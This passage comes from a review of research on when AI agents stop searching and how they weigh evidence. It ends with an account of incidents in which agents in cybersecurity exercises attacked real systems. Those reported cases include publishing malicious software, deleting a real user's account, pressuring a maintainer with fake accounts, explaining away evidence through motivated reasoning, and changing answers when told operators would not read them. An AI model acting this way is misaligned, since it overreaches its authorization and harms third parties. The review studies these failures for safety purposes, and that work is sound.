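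- **Evidence:** whether the search results satisfy the requirement, refute it or leave it unknown.
- **Belief:** whether the agent affirms the requirement, denies it or doesn't address it.

Ko and colleagues identify four patterns that lead to underverified answers (those with at least one unsupported requirement), and one trajectory can contain several of them:

| Pattern | Evidence | Agent's belief or behaviour |
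|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Affirms the requirement |
| Overlooked refutation | Refuted | Fails to deny the requirement |
| Stagnation | Unknown for at least one requirement | Makes no progress in its last three steps |
| Premature exit | Unknown | Answers without ever addressing the requirement |

Stagnation usually means the agent has searched repeatedly for the same thing. The belief entries come from the agent's written reasoning, so they can leave out doubts it didn't write down.

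### One question in the ledger

One question was which rabbi had worked, by August 3, 2024, for both Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. The correct answer is Abraham J. Feldman, who served Keneseth Israel from 1920 to 1925 and Beth Israel from 1925 to 1968.

The agent's first searches turned up Stephen Fuchs, the senior rabbi at Beth Israel from 1997 to 2011. It then searched for his name together with "Keneseth Israel" several times, with small changes in wording, and got much the same results. It never found a page stating that he had worked there, but gave him as its answer. The final ledger was:

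| Requirement | Evidence | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Is a rabbi | Satisfied | Affirmed |
| Worked for Keneseth Israel | Satisfied, because he "officiated at the wedding" and the result mentions Keneseth Israel | Affirmed |
| Worked for Beth Israel | Satisfied, because he was senior rabbi there until 2011 | Affirmed |
| Held both positions by August 3, 2024 | Not satisfied, because he took a post in Florida in summer 2024 | Not addressed |

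The ledger correctly classifies the answer as underverified, but for the wrong reason. Officiating at a wedding doesn't show that Fuchs worked for the congregation, and the search result had words missing between the wedding and the congregation's name. The evidence for the second requirement should have been marked "unknown", which would make the agent's claim a bare assertion. The post in Florida doesn't show that he never held the two earlier positions. Without that second mistake, the evaluator would probably have passed a wrong answer as fully verified.

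### How often answers were underverified

Ko and colleagues tested agents that developers had trained for search, as well as general models with a prompt called ReAct, which has them alternate between reasoning and using tools. The results for five of the agents were:

| Agent | Correct | Underverified | Both correct and underverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% | 8% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% | 15% |
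| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 19% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% | 8% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 22% |

Even for Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent, about a third of the correct answers were underverified. For ReAct with the larger model, more than half were. ReAct was slightly more accurate with the larger model than with the smaller one, but it verified far fewer of its answers. This may be because the larger model remembers more facts and can guess correctly more often.

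More capable agents also failed in different ways. Tongyi ignored a requirement (a premature exit) in 33% of trajectories, compared with 55% for ReAct with the smaller model. But it claimed without evidence that it had met a requirement (a bare assertion) in 20%, compared with 7% for ReAct.

Human annotators checked the evaluator on 30 answers, half of which it had classed as underverified. Individual annotators agreed with it 93% of the time, and their majority verdict matched its verdict on every answer. But all 30 answers came from trajectories with fewer than six rounds of tool calls, while the ReAct agents averaged more than 40 turns. The annotators also judged only whether an answer was verified, so the check doesn't show how accurately the evaluator assigns the four patterns.

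### Showing agents the ledger

Agents that lose track of what they have verified might do better if they were shown it. Ko and colleagues tested this with LiveLedger, which updates the evidence entries after each search and adds them to the text the agent reads next. The largest improvement was in ReAct with gpt-oss-120b, whose underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% while its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. The paper's abstract gives these changes as 26.5% and 11.6%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, underverified answers fell by 35% and accuracy rose by 30%.

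The other two agents improved less. ReAct with the smaller model gained 5.1 points in accuracy, but all of the gain came from underverified correct answers. Tongyi gained 2.2 points, or about five questions out of 215, and its rate of underverified answers fell only slightly, from 52.1% to 51.4%. Both agents also made more bare assertions, by 5.6 points for the smaller ReAct agent and 7.9 for Tongyi. The ledger may have prompted them to address more requirements without finding the evidence.

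A simple reminder reduced underverified answers almost as much. Whenever ReAct with the larger model was about to answer, the researchers added "Wait" and a sentence about checking that it had verified all the constraints, up to three times. Underverified answers fell to 52.9%, but accuracy rose only to 41.3%, and the agent took an average of 70.5 turns. With LiveLedger it took 41.6 turns and considered more candidates. The reminder mostly led the agent to verify answers that were already correct, while LiveLedger also helped it to replace wrong ones. (The turn counts leave out the extra work of updating the ledger.)

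In this comparison, gpt-oss-120b wrote the LiveLedger entries during the task and also judged whether the final answers were verified. If it mistakes a wedding for a job, it can give the agent a false tick and then accept the same evidence when it grades the answer. Underverified answers could therefore have fallen partly because the agent was guided by the same model that later graded it. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem because another model, GPT-5, compared the answers with an answer key.

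That answer key also had errors. With LiveLedger, the larger ReAct agent gave 37 answers that were verified but marked wrong. Ko and colleagues reviewed them with the help of ChatGPT and concluded that 24 were correct answers missing from the key. Of the other 13, six were reasoning errors, five relied on unreliable or outdated sources, and two were mistakes by the evaluator. The agent had far fewer verified answers marked wrong without LiveLedger, so correcting the key would probably make the improvement larger.

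### The same errors in software documentation

The agents in these two studies used open models from 2025 or earlier. DoGBench tested more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on writing documentation for software users. Each of its 292 tasks gives an agent a software project and either a code change or a report that something is missing from the documentation. The agent should update the documentation in 205 tasks and leave it unchanged in the other 87. The best agent, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 47.3 out of 100 on the 117 tasks reserved for the main test.

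Liu and colleagues then examined the trajectories behind 1,267 submissions and assigned causes to their defects. In 33.1% of submissions, the agent stopped before it reached the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it updated the first suitable page it found and missed others that needed the same change. In 26.3%, it misread partial evidence or drew too broad a conclusion from it. For example, one agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software, uses a new method by default for both installations and upgrades. The default applies only to new installations, as the agent explained further down the page.

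Some agents also made the closed-world error. They searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose, even though the missing page could have been the gap they were supposed to fill.

Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the causes of these agents' failures and the length of their trajectories, and the agents put almost no extra effort into harder tasks (the rank correlation was about 0.03). The number of steps is a poor measure of premature stopping, because an agent can stop investigating early and then spend many steps drafting and polishing.

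The agents also made the opposite error, editing when no change was needed. In the main test, GPT-5.5 made unnecessary edits in 25 of the 35 tasks that called for none, but missed a needed update in only 3 of the other 82. Claude Opus 4.8 made unnecessary edits in 5 and missed needed updates in 17. Some of the edits counted as unnecessary may have been useful, because for some tasks the only evidence that no change was needed was that the project hadn't made one within 90 days.

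The test environment had no internet access, but this probably explains few of the failures. Of 683 trajectories from tasks that no agent completed acceptably, only 10 contained an attempt to fetch outside evidence needed for a correct update. The causes of the failures are less certain. Liu and colleagues found 93.9% agreement between their scoring model and human judgements on 330 criteria, but those criteria concerned the quality of the documentation, not why an agent had gone wrong.

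### How far to trust the judges

A model's reliability as a judge can depend heavily on how it receives the evidence. Nam and colleagues found that a judge working directly from screenshots of trajectories agreed with human judgements 58–72% of the time. The same judge agreed 89–97% of the time when it worked from a list of the evidence visible in those screenshots. Sang and colleagues found that their graphs predicted whether an answer was right more accurately than a model that read the raw trajectory. A judge that is reliable on short or tidied-up records may therefore be unreliable on long, raw ones.

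People can often agree on what evidence a task requires, at least when they share guidelines. For 50 of the tasks in EVIDENT, two annotators independently listed what an agent would need to see, and their lists matched for 48. But studies set different standards. Ko and colleagues require support for every part of the question and don't count facts from the model's memory, while SeekBench's judge can accept results that answer only the agent's latest query. Both studies tested Search-R1. It answered without good evidence in 22.6% of trajectories by SeekBench's standard, and gave underverified answers to 93.5% of the questions that Ko and colleagues used. Those questions were also harder, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the standard.

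## Experiments that control what evidence can be found

An agent that gives a poorly supported answer may have stopped too soon, or it may have searched sensibly and been unlucky. Researchers often can't tell which from transcripts of searches on the open web, because nobody knows everything the agent could have found. They can avoid this problem by building the task themselves. Suppose they give an agent a private web of 200 pages and put the only reliable founding date for Marlow Instruments on one of them. An agent that answers without opening that page has stopped too soon, even if its answer is right. If the researchers delete the page, the agent should reply that it couldn't find the date. They can also run a simple search program on the same pages to see how well an agent could have done in the same number of steps.

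### Removing the right answer

Handler and colleagues used 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical question sets, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half of them. They told five models to pick the best option or abstain if none was appropriate. The models did not know which questions had changed. A second, more cautious prompt added that they must abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The models still picked an option on this share of the altered questions:

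| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, cautious prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The cautious prompt lowered the accuracy of four of the models on the unaltered questions by an average of only 1.0 percentage point. Grok 3 improved the most but also lost more right answers.

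This experiment tested models answering questions without tools. They had nothing to look up, so the results show how readily they commit to an answer but not when they would stop searching. Some models may also have taken "best" literally and chosen the least bad of the remaining treatments, since the right answer to a medical exam question is often the best of several imperfect ones.

Handler and colleagues also gave the models 861 open-ended health questions, and judged that they answered too readily on 30% of them. Among questions that lacked context, the rate averaged 81% for those that seemed low-risk and 19% for those that seemed urgent. Models may therefore respond to signs of danger more than to missing information. But in the ordinary prompt the researchers asked for a "clear, direct" response, and on the low-risk questions they counted any direct answer without a request for clarification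 as a failure. The main judge was GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested and the one with the lowest failure rate.

Another 191 questions were designed to draw unsafe advice from the models. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 both endorsed the plan. On average, the models failed 78% of these questions. Claude had the lowest failure rate, 59%, although it had picked an option most often in the multiple-choice test. The tests therefore don't seem to measure a single tendency to commit too early.

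### Searching for something that does not exist

Xie and colleagues gave models a search engine and two sets of questions: 594 that had no proper answer and 594 answerable ones of similar wording and length. As they raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its rate of proper abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its overall accuracy on the two kinds of question was 60.85% with up to three searches and 60.05% with up to 19, while the cost of each correct reply nearly doubled.

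In some cases a search turned a correct abstention into a wrong answer. Without a search engine, Llama 3.2 3B responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by asking which shooting the user meant. After one search, it named a guitarist who was on stage during a shooting at an Ohio nightclub in 2004. Kimi-K2 first replied that Atlantis has no verified location, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. In both cases the search returned something that looked like an answer, although the question was still unanswerable.

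Web pages and encyclopedias mostly record what people know. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained on 16–20% of the questions when none of the documents contained such a sign, and on 89–99% when all of them did. The documents may not have caused this difference, because the most obviously unanswerable questions may also attract the most documents that point this out. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question that indicated it had no answer, the abstention rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search engine seldom returned them.

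Searching does less harm overall than the averages suggest. Much of the fall in abstention across the nine models came from Hermes3-3B, a small model whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The published average without search, 54.7%, is about a point higher than the average of the nine models' individual figures.) The marking is also sometimes harsh. One question labelled unanswerable asks where the star of Bethlehem is. GPT-4o-mini searched and described the silver star that marks the traditional site of Jesus's birth in the Church of the Nativity. That may be what the user wanted, but Xie and colleagues count it as a failure to abstain.

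### Settling for a good answer when a better one exists

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested the opposite situation, in which a better answer always exists and persistence helps. In their HillSearch task, a hidden function assigns a height to every number from 0 to 10. It has seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak with a height of 20. The model names 48 numbers, one at a time, and learns the height at each. Its score is the greatest height it found divided by the function's maximum, so a model that explores only the low hills scores at most about 0.25.

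The researchers compared the models with a program a few lines long, which spends 80% of its queries on random points across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far. They also split a model's 48 queries among separate runs that could not see each other's results, and kept the best height from any run.

| Model | One run of 48 queries | Two runs of 24 | Four runs of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
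| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | – | – |

In the failed run that JafariRaviz and colleagues plotted, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and then spent the other 42 near low hills. A larger budget doesn't reliably help. GPT-5 scored 0.85 with 36 queries but 0.72 with 48. Models also did worse than simple programs on the two other tasks, a tree of hidden rewards and a logic puzzle.

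The program's strategy suits this landscape unusually well. If the function had one broad hill, using 38 queries on scattered points would be wasteful, so the experiment shows only that the models explored too little for this kind of problem. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning effort, although more reasoning helped GPT-5 nano but hurt GPT-5 mini.

The gains from splitting the budget are surprising, because a single run could ask all the same questions as the four short ones. Splitting therefore can't beat the best possible single run. It can beat a run that commits early, though. Suppose a model finds the peak 30% of the time with 48 queries and 15% of the time with 12. Four short runs would find it at least once with probability

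1 − (1 − 0.15)⁴ ≈ 0.48.

The model gets four first guesses instead of one. The advantage disappears when long runs usually succeed. If one long run always found the peak and a short run found it half the time, four short runs would find it only 94% of the time.

A second remedy replaced the transcript with a summary at intervals. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summary also listed the unexplored parts of the range and included a question about whether the model was stuck near a low hill, so the improvement may have come from those hints as much as from the shorter record.

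Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, found similar behaviour in a newer model and a more realistic setting. They built simulated online shops in which exactly one product meets all the user's requirements and is best on every stated preference. In a neutral shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs. Another version of the shop had the same products and prices but promoted products other than the best one through rankings, adverts and discounts. There the agent bought the best product in none of 50 runs, and every time it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable. The 90% success rate doesn't prove that the agent was thorough in the neutral shop, since it may have stopped just as early and found the best product near the top.

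Looking at more products would not have prevented every failure. In a smaller shop, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. In 23 other failed runs, agents found the best product but rejected it because they misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, most often the full price. GPT-5.6 Sol also made a premature assumption about what users wanted. When a request stated two equal preferences, it usually chose from the products it had looked at and bought the one that best met the first preference.

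### Tests that cannot prove a guess wrong

An agent can also run many checks and learn nothing from them. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted the rule. A typical first guess is "numbers that go up by two". Someone who believes this might try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and get a yes each time. But the rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and every triple that goes up by two fits that rule too.

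Suppose a person at first thinks these two rules are equally likely. Both rules give a yes to 8, 10, 12, so that answer should leave the odds at 50:50, and so should the answers to ten more triples like it. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show which one is right, because one rule gives a yes and the other a no. Anyone who grows more certain with each yes to triples like 8, 10, 12 is counting as evidence tests that their guess could not have failed.

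An agent does the same when it puts its guess into the query. If it searches for "Marlow Instruments 2011", it will tend to find pages that mention 2011, including copies of the directory entry it started from. It would probably find those copies even if the true year were 2009. A search for "Marlow Instruments company registration" could prove the guess wrong.

Confirming tests can expose a guess that is too broad, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "goes up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is wrong. Confirming tests mislead when the guess is narrower than the true rule, as in Wason's task.

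In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 80 puzzles of this kind, with up to 45 tests each. Each model stated its current guess before every test, so the researchers could calculate the ratio of tests that contradicted the guess to tests that fitted it. In Wason's study, this ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first rule was wrong. All eleven models had ratios below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, so they all preferred confirming tests. They solved between 6% and 73% of the puzzles.

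Models with higher ratios tended to solve more puzzles, but the ratio is only part of the explanation. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on techniques that help people:

- **Think in opposites:** the model picks a property of its last triple and reverses it in the next.
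- **Two goals:** the model looks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

The paper's headline result, a rise in success from 42% to 56%, matches the average for only the six models that reasoned at length. Success for the other five rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second. QwQ-32B, one of the six, improved from 50% to 59% with the first prompt although its ratio hardly changed, so the prompts may also have helped in other ways. The study measured which tests the models chose and whether they found the rule, but not how certain they became.

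### One fault or two?

Stopping too soon and searching too long could have separate causes, or both could happen because the decision to stop depends too little on the evidence. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested for both errors using questions that require several facts, each paired with a small collection of text containing all the required facts. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 used all eight permitted rounds of searching on 78–88% of questions. The 7-billion-parameter version almost always stopped by itself, but on 51–79% of questions it stopped before finding support for every required fact.

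Roh and Han applied the same rule to both agents. An agent could stop only when a small checking model found support in the retrieved text for every fact on a list of required facts. For the smaller agent, the rule cut the number of rounds by 20–45%, with little effect on accuracy. For the larger one, they extended the searches that had ended too soon, and accuracy on 511 such questions from one dataset rose from 16% to 32%. Always using all eight rounds gave 31%, so the gain came from continuing to search, while the rule determined when to stop.

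These results used lists of facts from the datasets' own annotations, which a real agent wouldn't have. When a model wrote the lists from the question alone, the smaller agent used only 2–18% fewer rounds, but the larger agent's accuracy improved almost as much as it had with the annotated lists.

Correcting both errors with one rule doesn't prove that they share a cause, especially since they came from different agents. Other experiments suggest more directly that decisions depend on things other than the evidence. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain from the same unanswerable question if the earlier questions in the conversation had been answerable. *SAAS* (2026), a study of training, also attributes redundant searches to a failure to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

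If a model can't tell good evidence from bad, a prompt that encourages caution should reduce unjustified answers only by increasing unnecessary abstentions. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) reports this pattern in a test of whether three models made the closed-world assumption (that a missing entry means "no") only when the records were complete. By default, the models concluded "no" from a missing entry too readily. A prompt encouraging abstention reduced that error but made them reply "unknown" more often when the records justified a "no".

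The trade-off was much better in other studies. Xie and colleagues found that a prompt with examples of proper abstention raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. Most of the models Handler and colleagues tested also lost few right answers when they became more cautious. These models evidently had some ability to tell when they should abstain, but did not use it under ordinary prompts.

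Searching more does not by itself make agents base their decisions on evidence. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a tool to check, before buying anything, whether its search was complete and whether any missing fact could change its choice. With this tool and a fixed written version of the user's request, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 runs in the large shop, up from zero. A prompt with similar advice made agents take nearly as many extra steps but led to only 2 successes in 15.

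*SearchAuditor* (2026) compared the failures of eight search agents. The median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across the agents. Those that searched least never retrieved the decisive evidence in 29–33% of their failures, compared with 16–19% for those that searched most. More than half of the failures among the agents that searched most came from losing track of possible answers or ignoring part of the question. So a single fault may explain much of both early and late stopping, but an agent that always stopped at the right time could still misread what it had found.

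## Incidents in which agents misread or did not check the evidence

In 2026, several AI agents misread evidence about where they were and attacked real companies. A September assessment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers four such incidents. All occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into systems unrelated to the exercise, as did an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model.

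The instructions also didn't list which systems the agents could attack. Opus 4.7 made its mistake in four runs, and the other models made theirs in one run each. The agents started with a false premise, but the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gave them plenty of time to discover the error.

### The same evidence judged alone and during the run

Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a fresh instance of the same model, without the earlier context, and asked it to judge whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. It then compared these judgements with what Mythos 5 had written during the run. It did the same for the part of the research model's run in which that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

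| Model | Judged real by fresh instances | Judged real during the run | Judged simulated during the run | Ambiguous or no view during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The comparison isn't quite fair to the working agents. The fresh instances had to answer the question, while the working agents could ignore it. The instructions also gave the working agents a good reason to expect a simulation, and the fresh instances hadn't read them.

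But the instructions can justify that belief only until enough evidence against it accumulates. Suppose they left a 1% chance that the internet was real, and each new result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One such result would raise the chance only to about 2%, so an agent could recognize it as a sign of the real internet and still sensibly believe in the simulation. Ten independent results like it would raise the chance to about 91% (from odds of 1:99 to 1,024:99).

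An agent can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet. Every result is then as likely in the simulation as on the real internet, so nothing the agent finds can count as evidence that it is not in a simulation. The agent is then like the people in Wason's experiment who ran only tests that their guess would pass.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account of the incidents, reports that the model gave two reasons. It didn't recognize the organizations that had issued the security certificates for its connections, and the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was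 correct. A model's training data ends before people start using the model, so an unfamiliar date is very weak evidence of a fake environment.

It never seriously reconsidered. When security companies' automatic scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although it had seen much more of the real internet. The rate rose to about 40% after the harness condensed the long record for the second time, which might suggest that the accumulated record had strengthened the belief. This is weak evidence, because the rate fell after the first condensing.

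The research model checked much more, running tests and writing roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning about whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence was confusing. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this stretch of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Its checks did not help much because it readily accepted signs of a simulation and demanded much stronger evidence that the internet was real.

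### A reachable target taken for an authorized one

The Opus 4.7 incident closely resembles the Marlow example. The fictional company in the exercise had almost the same name as a real one. The agent hadn't found the hidden data after about 1,800 actions against the intended target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real company's website. It recognized that the site was real, but then assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

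That inference would have been reasonable in a sealed network, where the organizers would have put everything there on purpose. But if the agent could reach a real company's website, the network probably wasn't sealed, so discovering that the site was real should have weakened the agent's only reason for thinking it had permission.

Anthropic paused the recording at various points during the attack and asked Opus 4.7 about its situation. When asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. It was unsure in the remaining cases. Anthropic also asked how likely three explanations were. On average, the model gave 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

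When Anthropic replayed key moments without a prompt about permission, the model's reasoning questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. After a second question about who exactly had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. This shows that the model could recognize the problem once someone pointed to it, but it doesn't prove that the model had known all along, because the question contains a hint at the right answer.

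Because of this assumption, Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account. It acknowledged in one of its answers that this had probably removed a real person's record. It had no human to ask during the run, but it could have left the site alone.

Anthropic then edited the recording to find out which belief the attack depended on. In replays of the unedited version, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), as one would expect of a model that already thought the company was real. The rate fell to 23% when the site carried a notice that access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read. It fell to zero when the operator sent a message prohibiting access.

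Opus 4.7 therefore did respond to evidence about permission when it saw some. Its main failure was that it made an assumption prematurely and didn't look for evidence to test it.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption, treating its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps. In 1% of steps it considered that they might belong to someone else, and it never considered whether it had permission.

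### Reminders that lose their force

*Resampling* means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded trajectory, sometimes after editing the recording, to see what it does next. Anthropic used it to test whether Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. The researchers edited the recording to add a user message that limited the scope to the systems named in the task and prohibited the agent from interacting with any others.

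The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it read. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The runs of Opus 4.7 and the research model showed the same pattern.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, but the method may exaggerate it. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original run, which had no reminder. If so, the restarted model saw a record in which it had apparently read the instruction and ignored it up to three times. An agent that received the reminder live would usually have stopped at once and never built up such a record. Still, the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model's earlier replies can make it persist in a wrong guess. It also suggests that an instruction near the start of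 a 30-hour run may have little influence by the end.

### A way to give up

The exercises also favoured carrying on because the research model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left it unable to complete the task by legitimate means. The model had started to look elsewhere only after the shutdown.

Anthropic edited the instructions to say that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it believed that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid justification. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it always used the command within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns 40% of the time.

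The offer may have worked in more than one way. It removed the penalty for giving up, which is the change Kalai and colleagues want in benchmark scoring, but the model also learned from it that the environment might be faulty. The model had been explaining every oddity as part of the exercise, and now it had another explanation. Anthropic didn't test the two effects separately.

The early Opus 4.6 model tried to give up without any such encouragement. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized this, and used a command to abort the task. The command failed because of an error in the harness, which required the model to continue. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's machine.

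### How lucky was the model that stopped?

The research model eventually saw the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic found this encouraging because the research model, the most recent of the three in that report, was the only one to stop without being prompted.

Resampling suggested that the model had stopped by luck. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point and let it continue for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). The true figure would be lower if a model that ignores the name once tends to keep ignoring it, and the attack might then have continued indefinitely.

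The evidence had some effect, since the model never stopped when a fictitious company's name replaced the real one. It always stopped when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real. The model had difficulty reaching that conclusion from the evidence.

In another test, the model saw unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, and in every replay this kept it from attacking the real systems. But it then always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. Because the task was impossible and the model had no way to abandon it, this search could easily have led to the same mistake.

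### Error, bias or indifference

Anthropic at first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. On this reading, the agents made an honest mistake, because they had false instructions, security exercises often contain realistic details, and attacking the target was the assigned task.

Outside critics objected that nobody can establish what a model believes from its stated reasoning alone, and that the model might have adopted the belief because it permitted the attack. They also pointed out that three models in three different exercises don't make a fair comparison, a limitation partly conceded in the July account.

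The company had changed its position by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, although it still partly blamed the misleading instructions. The September assessment went further, acknowledging that the company should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed. It describes the motivated reasoning as *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions.

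A third possibility is that the model didn't much care whether the systems were real. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. (All five concerned practical questions, and none came while it was considering a harmful action.)

These readings lead to different predictions about what an agent will do as the evidence that the systems are real gets stronger. An honestly mistaken agent should attack less often, an indifferent one should attack just as often, and a biased one should explain the evidence away until it no longer can.

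Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan and added clues that the internet was real. The clues raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without them. A simple mistake doesn't easily explain this, because the model had noticed the possibility that should have stopped it. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model then never published the package by its original route, which doesn't fit complete indifference, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

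The model's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the facts. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. It was then reminded that it had promised not to act against a real target. Although this gave it no new evidence, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% and carried on.

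In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately switched on internet access for its own cybersecurity test, so a faulty network was not to blame. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

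*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied simulated versions of that test for the institute. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as evidence of a fault even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

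The incidents need different explanations. Opus 4.7's behavior is closest to an honest but careless mistake, since it stopped when it learned that it had no permission. The research model tested its beliefs but misjudged the results in a consistent direction, which looks like bias. Mythos 5 showed the same bias more strongly and was also willing to go ahead while in doubt. Even a 5% chance that the victims are real would be a good reason for a person not to publish malicious software, so an agent that stops only when it is nearly certain they are real has a problem beyond how it reads the evidence.

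### Whether the models privately knew

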